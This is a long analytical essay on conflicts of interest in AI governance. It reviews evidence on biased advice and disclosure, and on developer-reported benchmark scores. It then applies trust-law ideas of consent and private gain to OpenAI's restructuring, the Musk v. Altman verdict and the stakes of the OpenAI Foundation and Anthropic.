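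Fund companies protected their own worst funds in the plans they ran. Among funds in the bottom tenth for returns over the previous three years, plans dropped 25.5% of outside companies' funds each year, but only 13.7% of funds belonging to the company running the plan. For the best funds, the rate was about 15% in both cases. The companies' own weak funds that stayed in the plans trailed comparable investments by about 4% over the next year, which is evidence against the explanation that the companies kept them because they knew the funds were about to recover.

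Pool and colleagues also found that the companies' own funds charged lower fees on average, partly because more of them were index funds. This favours permitting the conflict, since a ban would have removed some cheap options for savers. The study can't show who was responsible for each decision, because employers share control of the menu. Some employers may accept a little favouritism in return for cheaper administration.

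Fund companies removed their own weak funds at about 54% of the rate for outsiders' funds, which gives a rough idea of how much worse a conflicted reviewer does. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 70% of harmful deals. A reviewer who did only 54% as well would catch about 38%, and review would be no better than a ban even for ordinary contracts, where a harmful deal costs 50. This figure is only illustrative, because pension menus are not supply contracts. Still, a company that lets interested colleagues review each other's deals can't assume it is getting most of the benefit of a review.

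The closest of these studies to AI safety is about product recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Stock options let an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so the executive gains if the share price rises and loses nothing if it falls. The larger the share of options in a chief executive's pay over two years, the more likely the company was to recall a product in the next year. According to a press report quoted in *Stock options* (2016), increasing options from 25% to 75% of pay raised the probability of a recall by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

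This is a correlation, and boards don't grant options at random. A board that wants a company to move fast may both pay in options and hurry products to market. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that the link was also weaker for long-serving chief executives and more or less absent for founders. Wowak suggests that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. The study did not test grants of restricted stock, whose holders do lose money when the price falls.

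### Whether honest people are affected

None of this evidence distinguishes biased judgment from deliberate self-interest. A fund manager who keeps a weak fund on the menu may believe it will recover, or may just want the fees. An experiment can tell these apart by asking people what they really think.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students act as advisers or estimators in judging the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down an estimate. Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Advisers in one group did too, but advisers in the other two groups earned more if the estimator guessed too high. One of those two groups had to disclose this incentive in bold type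 under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The financial interest raised the amounts advisers suggested, and disclosing it raised them further.

Each adviser also made a private estimate of the jar's value and could earn up to $2 for getting it right. These estimates averaged $15.62 without a conflict, $16.79 with an undisclosed one and $16.95 with a disclosed one, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The advisers' advice, however, went up by several dollars when they had a conflict, so on average they seem to have known that they were exaggerating. The best-known experiment on conflicts of interest is therefore good evidence that financial interests distort advice, but weak evidence that they distort honest judgment.

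Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that in practice most bias from conflicts of interest is unintentional. A doctor with ties to a drug company rarely knows for certain that another treatment would be better. If the drug is plausibly the right choice, the doctor can prescribe it and sincerely believe that the patient came first. This claim is very plausible, and decades of research on motivated reasoning support it, but the coin-jar experiments do not prove it.

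Legal penalties can deter deliberate exaggeration but not a bias that the person hasn't noticed, so if Cain and Banker are right, the only reliable remedy is to remove the interest or the person. The strict rule does this without a court having to decide whether the bias was deliberate.

### Whether outsiders can correct for it

When the estimators in the coin experiment learned of the adviser's conflict, they discounted the adviser's suggestion by about $2.50 more, but the suggestion had gone up by $4. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69, and their earnings fell from $1.59 a round to $1.25, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel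 less guilty because they have given a warning.

The design was flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and the undisclosed conflict did the estimators no measurable harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis, describes a second study that fixed this by using the sale prices of four local houses. Its 261 participants got much better information and kept the same partner for all four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their answers more accurate. But disclosure again made the advice worse, by about $19,000 a house.

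Even a blunt warning may not help much. In another experiment in the thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Savers in the 401(k) plans, who had real money at stake, also did not move their savings away from the weak funds that fund companies had kept on the menu.

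Cain and Banker review three sets of laboratory studies in which disclosure reduced bias under certain conditions. Koch and Schmidt found this when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, Church and Kuang when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that many of the advisers in these experiments were telling identifiable lies. In Koch and Schmidt's design, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was exposed as a lie once that value was revealed. Cain and Banker are defending Cain's own earlier work, but the objection is a good one. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another version of the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make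 things worse. They also thought it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even weaken the reputational penalty for being wrong. In the theoretical model in *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), experts want to seem competent, and everyone eventually learns who was right. Once readers know that an expert has a conflict, they give less weight to a report that favors that interest. But if the report turns out to be wrong, they attribute the error to the known bias rather than a lack of ability.

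OpenAI's directors have the same problem as the estimators when Altman recommends Helion. They know he has a stake in it, but not how much to discount his opinion of fusion power.

### Studies of AI itself

There is very little direct evidence on whether taking an AI company's money, or working there, changes what researchers conclude about AI. Only nine of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they worked at a frontier AI company, too few to compare usefully with the rest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures how influential company-funded papers are, not whether their findings favour the funder. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research into language processing, mostly argues by analogy with medicine and nutrition. Direct evidence is hard to gather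 partly because technology companies control much of the data that outsiders would need, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains.

Financial interests may affect which questions people ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that company researchers increasingly treat bias as a feature of the model's personality to deal with before release, rather than something to measure once people are using it. That may reflect their expertise as much as their employer's interest. Readers often can't check whether interests played a part, because disclosure is inconsistent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose.

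There is more evidence on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to advertise their models. OpenAI funded a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train on the problems. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the "results were fudged a little bit", as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts. These are individual cases, and the first doesn't show that o3's score was wrong.

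Systematic comparisons are less clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers reported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers about 50,000 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had published a result. When more than one had, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on which results count as comparable. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but it is often impossible to tell because the reports leave those settings out. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had tested, the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports gave about 17% of them.

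The best contrary evidence is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If companies were gaming the tests they advertise, their models should look stronger on those tests than on others. The models did look stronger, but only by 0.12 units on a scale where models were improving by about 0.55 a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, because it used only 19 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as advertised if any one of eight companies had ever reported a score on it.

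Studies of AI's usefulness also have funders with a stake in the results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes GitHub's controlled studies of its own coding assistant as rigorous, but warns readers to take the source of funding into account. The field lacks a comparison like Oostrom's, in which people with different interests test the same product in the same way.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

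In most of these studies, someone eventually learned the right answer. The experimenters could count the coins, and Pool and colleagues could look up the next year's returns. If an AI developer releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the decision may have been sound or merely lucky, and nobody finds out what a delay would have achieved. So the size of the effect in AI can't be inferred from studies of coins or pensions. Financial interests probably still bias judgment in the same direction, because uncertainty makes it easier for people to believe what suits them.

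A company can reduce the uncertainty by deciding, before it tests a model, which results would stop the release, and by publishing all the results. Like pre-registering a drug trial, this should limit the bias that comes from picking convenient results. It would do less to prevent the company from choosing an easy test.

AI companies also make their big decisions in groups, while the coin advisers worked alone. Groups can still show favouritism, as they did with the pension menus, which an employer and a fund company set together under a legal duty to act solely in the savers' interest. Adding people with a different interest may help more. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that industry funded jointly with others. Again, this could partly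 reflect which drugs attract outside money. But enlarging a group would not add a different interest if everyone in it holds shares in the company.

There are also few decisions to examine at AI companies. Pool and colleagues studied more than 18,000 fund removals, and no single removal would have proved anything. A board that approves a handful of major models a year will never make enough decisions for an outsider to find a pattern. The feedback that made disclosure work in some experiments is therefore mostly missing, which is a point in favour of the strict rule.

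The sums also differ. An adviser in the coin experiment could make at most $5.50 a round from a high guess, while some stakes in AI companies are worth billions. Larger sums may distort judgment more, but they also draw scrutiny from lawyers, journalists and regulators, and none of these studies tested sums that large.

Wowak's finding about founders offers limited reassurance about the several AI companies that founders run or help to run. A recall hurts the company as well as its customers, so a founder who wants to protect the company has a good reason to prevent one. That motive is much weaker when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders. Founders who own shares can lose no more than they have invested, however much damage a model does to everyone else.

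## Who can permit a steward to profit

Daniel could have bought Mia's house safely if someone entitled to allow the purchase had done so beforehand. Permission is an exception to both rules, so a trustee who has it can keep a gain that would otherwise go to the beneficiary. legalguide.ie's *Constructive Trusts II* reproduces Lord Justice Millett's statement that a fiduciary may not act for his own benefit "without the informed consent of his principal". If the principal is humanity, it is hard to find anyone who can consent.

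### Four sources of permission

The settlor can give permission in the terms of the trust. Ruth could have written in her will that Daniel may buy the house at an independent valuation. The house was hers, so she could let him benefit from it. Courts read such clauses narrowly, so a clause that lets Daniel buy the house would not let him rent it. They are also suspicious of clauses that trustees write for themselves. Under the Uniform Trust Code, if a trustee drafts a clause that shields him from liability, the clause is invalid unless he proves that it is fair and that the settlor was properly told about it.

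A beneficiary can consent if she is an adult of sound mind, knows her rights and the material facts, and has not been misled or pressured. She needs to know how much the trustee stands to gain, not just that he has some interest. Boardman wrote to the Phipps family about his plans, but the judge found that he had told them too little. Consent binds only the person who gives it. If Ruth had left the house to Mia and two cousins, an agreement with one cousin would not protect Daniel from claims by the others.

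A court can approve a deal in advance. The trustee has to disclose the facts and notify the people affected, and the judge has to find that the deal is in the beneficiaries' interest. Judges can also consent on behalf of people who cannot consent themselves. In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 allows a court to accept new terms for children and people not yet born, normally only if the change benefits them.

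Finally, a legislature can permit a class of gains by statute, as American states did for banks that deposit trust money with themselves. Illinois's version of section 802 lists both "applicable law" and the trust's terms as sources of authorization. The statute has to cover the gain in question, and the trustee has to meet any statutory conditions.

### What nobody can permit

In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), trustees held farmland for Paula Armitage, who was 17 when the trust began. She later sued them over how they had managed it. The trust deed made a trustee liable for a loss only if it came from "his own actual fraud". The English Court of Appeal upheld the clause, which protected honest trustees however lazy or careless they had been.

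Millett, who gave the main judgment, held that no clause could go further. Trustees owe an "irreducible core of obligations" to carry out the trust honestly and in good faith for the benefit of the beneficiaries. He wrote that there is no trust without duties the beneficiaries can enforce. Under his broad definition, a trustee is dishonest if he knowingly acts against the beneficiaries' interests, or doesn't care whether he does, even if he gains nothing himself.

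The clause in *Armitage* excused breaches of trust but did not permit them. If Ruth's will had a clause like that, Daniel might not have to pay for Mia's losses, but she could still ask a court to cancel his purchase or remove him. If the will instead permitted the purchase, buying the house would not be a breach. Neither kind of clause would protect him if he bought the house knowing that the sale was bad for her.

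Judged by this core, a public benefit corporation is far from a trust for humanity. Outside safety and security, a director of OpenAI Group may vote for a product she believes is slightly worse for the public but much better for stockholders. A trustee for humanity who did that would be dishonest in Millett's sense, even if she owned no shares. Delaware law allows the vote because the director serves several groups.

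### Asking humanity

More than eight billion people are alive, many of them children, and advanced AI may also affect people who are not yet born. Even the adults could not give informed consent without knowing the relevant facts, some of which AI companies keep secret for good reason. For example, a developer should not publish exactly how its model could help someone build a weapon. But consent to a private gain depends mostly on financial facts, such as who owns shares in which supplier, what those shares are worth and which decisions could change their value. Companies could safely publish most of this information.

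Nobody can ask all of humanity for permission, so any permission has to come from a substitute. Customers are the weakest candidate. When they accept a company's terms of use, they agree to the price, which is enough for an ordinary sale, but each customer consents only for herself. OpenAI counted more than 500 million ChatGPT users in May 2025, so more than seven billion people were not users. Customers also rarely know what the executives have invested in. A customer who did know, and objected, could stop using the product, but that would not protect her from what other people do with it.

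A legislature has more authority, because it can make rules for people who disagree with them and for children. It can hear secret evidence in private and repeal a permission that turns out badly. However, it represents only one state or country. Delaware has about a million inhabitants, and its legislature writes the conflict rules for companies whose products people use worldwide. Lawmakers also answer only to current voters. And a law that lets companies profit doesn't release a particular company from its own promise not to.

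A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and vote. An assembly is well suited to giving informed consent, because its members have time to learn and could see confidential figures if they agreed to keep them secret. Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, and then put the question to all voters in a 2018 referendum. The authority to change the constitution came from the referendum. No worldwide referendum could follow a global assembly on AI, so even a well-run assembly could only show what informed people would accept, not consent for everyone else. The assembly would also have its own conflict of interest if an AI company paid for it and chose its experts.

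An attorney general, unlike an assembly, already has the legal job of representing a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as their representative. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent more than a year on OpenAI's restructuring plans.

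### What OpenAI's founding documents allowed

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated December 2015, is the closest thing it has to a settlor's terms. The copy in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California, states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate dedicates the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting directors, officers or other private persons. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI also told the tax authorities it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment".

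The bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, were less strict. They allowed contracts in which a director had an interest, under much the same conditions as Delaware company law, so a director could sell the nonprofit something at a fair price. They also made the directors the nonprofit's only members, and only members could change the bylaws, so no donor had a vote on whether to loosen the rules further.

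The directors' power to approve deals was limited, however. The April 2025 open letter from Not for Private Gain cites Delaware case law holding that a deal does not bind a charity if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets, even if disinterested directors approved it.

OpenAI argues that there was no forbidden gain to authorize. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit transferred assets to a new for-profit company in 2019 and received a stake of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation. They argued that a charity may work through a business that also benefits employees and investors, and cited Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

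This is a good answer to the accusation that somebody took the charity's property. Charities can also own businesses, and businesses have to pay people. But that answer would not satisfy the no-profit rule, which, as *Rukhadze* confirmed, applies even when the beneficiary has lost nothing. If OpenAI's directors and officers were trustees, they would still need permission for any gain they made through their positions.

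### Whether non-objection is consent

In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments on safety and the nonprofit's control. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the restructuring.

The agreement with the California Attorney General is limited. Bonta "shall not object", provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material fact. He relied solely on that information, and the agreement ends by saying that he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

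This could reasonably be treated as consent. If a beneficiary knows all the facts and lets the trustee go ahead, a court may refuse to hear her complaint later. The attorneys general also investigated the plan and negotiated changes before letting it proceed. Investors have since relied on the new structure. Unless important new facts emerged, a court would probably be very reluctant to let either attorney general undo it.

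But agreeing to a structure doesn't mean agreeing to every gain that insiders make within it. The California agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't mention any director's outside investments. It also restates the directors' duty of loyalty, which suggests it wasn't meant to release them from that duty. If Mia, as an adult, let Daniel move her money to a new bank, she would not be agreeing to let him borrow it. Likewise, when the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, they did not approve OpenAI's contracts with Helion.

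Neither official claimed to have approved anyone's private gain. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". According to Latsonas, Jennings let it be known that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

OpenAI's page on its structure describes the same events as the result of "constructive dialogue" with both offices. Not for Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", though also a substantial improvement on the original plan. Its main financial objection concerned the nonprofit's right to all profit above the old limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit gave up that right and received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, along with a right to more shares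 if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that would be, or the details of the old limits, so the public can't tell whether the officials who represent it got a fair price.

The two officials also had other people to think about. Bonta signed on behalf of the people of California. In the agreement, OpenAI first commits to keeping its headquarters there, and the opening paragraphs mention jobs and tax revenue. These are proper concerns for a state official, but they don't benefit a farmer in Kenya or a child born in 2060. The trust code generally allows one person to represent another only if their interests don't conflict on the matter in question. Nothing suggests that Bonta traded safety for jobs, but a representative of humanity would ideally have nothing to gain from where the company pays its taxes.

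OpenAI could have asked a court to approve the gains as well as the structure. A judge could have heard objections in public, appointed someone to argue for future generations and given reasons for a decision that others could appeal. That would have been slower, and a judge knows no better than anyone else whether a restructuring will make AI safer. But for a specific deal, such as a contract with a company that a director partly owns, a court's permission is the closest available substitute for humanity's consent.

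### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had been free to profit. Musk, who had donated $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into an $800 billion business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the damages to go to a charitable trust and wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

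OpenAI denied that it had promised to remain a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk's donations came without conditions. Even if they did, the restrictions in the 2015 certificate would still have applied, though those are mainly a matter for the attorneys general.

The trial's outcome depended on whether Musk had sued within a three-year time limit. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk should have sued much earlier, because he stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the limits on profits ended. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez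 Rogers, twice refused to decide this before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors agreed with OpenAI on the time limit, the first question on the verdict form, and did not reach the others. The verdict was advisory until Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. In a separate session, an expert had just begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk announced that the jury was back.

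William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the verdict "substantive". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical and pointed out that it included no finding on the charitable trust. Molo is right about what the verdict decided. A time limit prevents one claimant from suing, but it doesn't mean anybody gave permission, and others may still be able to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, though Bonta's agreement would make it harder for him to challenge the restructuring itself.

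Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as warning of "a precedent to loot charities". Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. Even if Musk won, the likely result would be another trial rather than a ruling that the gains were improper.

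### Founders who write their own permission

Before anyone else is there to object, founders can write a charter that lets them profit. Whether that is legitimate depends on what they have already promised and what they tell the people who join later.

In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate* (1878), a group led by a banker paid £55,000 for the right to mine a Caribbean island. The group then set up a company, chose its directors and sold it the right for £110,000. Members of the public bought shares without knowing about the markup. The House of Lords let the company cancel the purchase because the group had neither told the shareholders nor given the company an independent board to examine the deal.

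In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a bootmaker sold his business to his own company for more than it was worth. The other shareholders were his wife and five of his children, who all knew the terms. After the company failed, the House of Lords let the sale stand, and the unpaid suppliers got nothing.

Founders can therefore give themselves shares if they fund the company with their own money and that of willing investors, have not previously promised to forgo private gain, and disclose the terms. Anthropic's founders are close to this case. They set up an ordinary stock company with a public benefit purpose, not a charity, and its investors knew that the founders owned part of it.

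OpenAI's case is harder. In a 2015 email to Musk, quoted in Not for Private Gain, Altman proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk therefore knew that private gain was part of the idea from the start. But OpenAI told everyone else in its certificate that it was not for private gain, and it went on to raise about $130 million in donations. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted "to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

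When OpenAI created shares in its success in 2019, its leaders were already running a charity with commitments to keep. They announced the change publicly and, according to their lawyers, reported it to California. This gave later investors and employees fair warning, but it could not serve as consent from the earlier donors or from the public the charity was meant to benefit. The directors were by then like Daniel rewriting Ruth's will after her death, and they needed permission from someone independent for any personal gain. If they had wanted to authorize it themselves, they should have done so in the 2015 certificate, where donors and tax officials could have read it.

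Even founders who made no earlier promise can't permit everything. The people an AI system might harm haven't agreed to the founders' terms, just as Salomon's suppliers hadn't agreed to his. Ruth could let Daniel profit from the house because she owned it. Founders can likewise permit gains from the money and work that they and their investors contribute, but they have no right to give up other people's safety. A founder who wants to keep the shares and also be regarded as humanity's trustee needs permission from outside the company, which a charter the founder wrote can't provide.

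## Revenue from selling AI

If Daniel rents out Mia's house, he is running a small business with trust property. Nobody can object, because the rent is hers. Selling AI likewise does not in itself breach the no-conflict or no-profit rule, and whether it does depends on who ends up with the money.

Money that a steward spends on the mission, or saves for it, is the trust's gain and breaches neither rule. Money owed to outside investors creates a conflict of duties, because the directors have to serve the public and also earn those investors a return. Money that reaches the decision-makers, usually through shares, is the steward's own profit, which a trustee could keep only with permission.

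Little of this money has become ordinary profit so far. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Investors and staff have gained mainly because their shares are worth more. Spending on the mission can add to that gain, since a new data center that helps researchers may also raise the share price. Growth in a company's value therefore shows who benefits more clearly than its revenue does.

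### Following $100 of growth

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation got about 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft got about 27%, according to figures in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That left about 47% for staff and other investors.

If the Group's value grows by $100, $26 belongs to the charity and $27 to Microsoft, an outside investor. The remaining $47 is divided among other outside investors, employees, and executives, including Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion in 2026. The no-profit rule has no minimum, so a trustee would need permission whether the decision-makers' part was $20 or 20 cents. The amount matters more under the no-conflict rule, which excuses trivial interests.

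The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts the company's value at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. The table shows what each stake would now be worth if the percentages had not changed.

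| Holder | Share | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | $325 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | $338 billion |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | $588 billion |

The percentages have probably shifted, because new shares dilute existing holders unless they buy some too. The $11 billion round alone would have cut a 26% stake to about 25.8%. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Orson Aguilar, 2026) still gave the Foundation's stake as 26% in July 2026, but that may just repeat the October figure. Part of the higher valuation is also just cash from new investors.

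At Anthropic, none of the $100 goes to a controlling charity, because the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no equity. All of it belongs to shareholders, and the mission benefits only through what the company spends and how carefully it acts. The same is true of DeepMind.

OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned any profit beyond the limit, according to *Profit or Purpose?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025), a discussion with the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) adds that the old structure capped employees' returns and required managers to put safety ahead of profit.

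The cap on returns worked a little like a professional trustee's fee, although a limit of a hundredfold is not much of a sacrifice. The law lets a bank that manages trusts earn money for its shareholders by charging a reasonable fee, while everything else in the trust belongs to the beneficiaries. Holders of ordinary shares, by contrast, keep their percentage of the growth however large it gets.

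### The Foundation's own stake

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) and the tax filing that Slashdot describes. That made it the largest US charity by assets.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) that the foundation has approved another $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. It is not classed as a private foundation, which would generally have to distribute about 5% of its investments each year, or more than $8 billion on $167 billion. It is also new to having money,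 and spending billions well takes time. For now, most of the charity's $26 is a claim on future wealth.

The Foundation's directors don't personally profit when the shares rise. A director with no shares and no other outside interest could therefore vote to release a model that adds billions to the endowment without breaking the no-conflict or no-profit rule.

The Foundation still has a reason to be lenient with the company it is supposed to restrain. If delaying a model for safety reasons cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by 2%, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $6.5 billion on paper, several times what the Foundation has approved in grants. A director who wanted to spend that money on curing diseases might sincerely think humanity would be better off if the release went ahead.

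That may mistake what the charity is for, though it isn't disloyal. The grants are only one way to pursue its mission. Chan Loui asks whether philanthropy should take its share of the money and go, and answers, "The purpose is very clear." She also suggests that a truly independent nonprofit might decide Anthropic was doing a better job and give it resources. A board whose endowment consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares would find it hard to consider doing that.

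The Foundation could reduce this conflict without giving up control by selling its ordinary shares. Bracy explains that it appoints the Group's directors through a special class of share, Class N, which is separate from its 26%, so it could sell the whole 26% and still choose the board. Bracy presents this as a risk to investors, who could end up in a company controlled by a body with no financial interest in it. For anyone worried about safety, that lack of financial interest is an advantage. American trustees also generally have to spread their investments anyway. The Foundation would have to sell gradually, because selling hundreds of billions of dollars of shares at once would depress the price. It would also give up future growth, which could pay for a lot of medical research.

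### What a PBC director has to balance

Unlike the Foundation's directors, the directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic are required by Delaware's statute to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each gets. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

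The statute also provides that owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A court applying trust law would find a conflict in any shareholding large enough to matter.

Even a director with no shares would have a conflict under trust law, because the director would owe duties to both investors and the public, much as the Kentucky bank owed loyalty to two sets of heirs. Trustees who owe duties to both sides need informed consent from both. Investors arguably consented by buying shares in a company whose certificate names a public benefit, but the public has not consented.

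Lawyers disagree about how far PBC directors may favour the mission. In *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* (Wiblin, 2025), Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write the Not for Private Gain letters, points out that the directors would have to weigh profit even if the nonprofit that appointed them wanted the mission to come first. Wiblin goes further in the summary, writing that by default directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) take nearly the opposite view, that any duties the guardians of OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions owe to investors do not stop them from putting the mission first.

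Fried and Reiter are probably closer to how a court would rule. A judge who defers to any sensible balance would be unlikely to punish a board that delayed a model for a stated safety reason, but the same deference would protect a board that released the model to make money. Whitmer was also speaking before OpenAI agreed that its directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, which means directors no longer balance the mission against other interests in the cases that worried him most.

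The duty is also hard to enforce. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be a $25 billion stake at OpenAI's November valuation. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so Anthropic's listing has greatly lowered the barrier. Wiblin noted in 2025 that there had been no reports of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce a PBC's mission in the more than ten years since Delaware passed the law. This is probably because the standard is easy to meet and few people who buy millions of dollars of shares want to sue to lower profits, though the companies may all have behaved well. When the hosts of *Profit or Purpose?* asked Chan Loui what such an aspirational duty meant, she said it was good PR.

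### The necessity argument

Companies defend their revenue by saying they can't pursue their mission without it. They argue that making AI safe requires careful developers to do research on the most capable models, and that investors won't fund this research without a return. They also argue that if careful developers stay out, less careful ones will build the same technology anyway.

The first premise has a good deal of truth in it. Researchers can't study how the most capable models behave without access to them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can get others to follow its example. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing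 to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

But Amodei concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and in the main text that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Outsiders can also do some of the safety research, though somebody still has to build the models they examine. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access to Anthropic's models.

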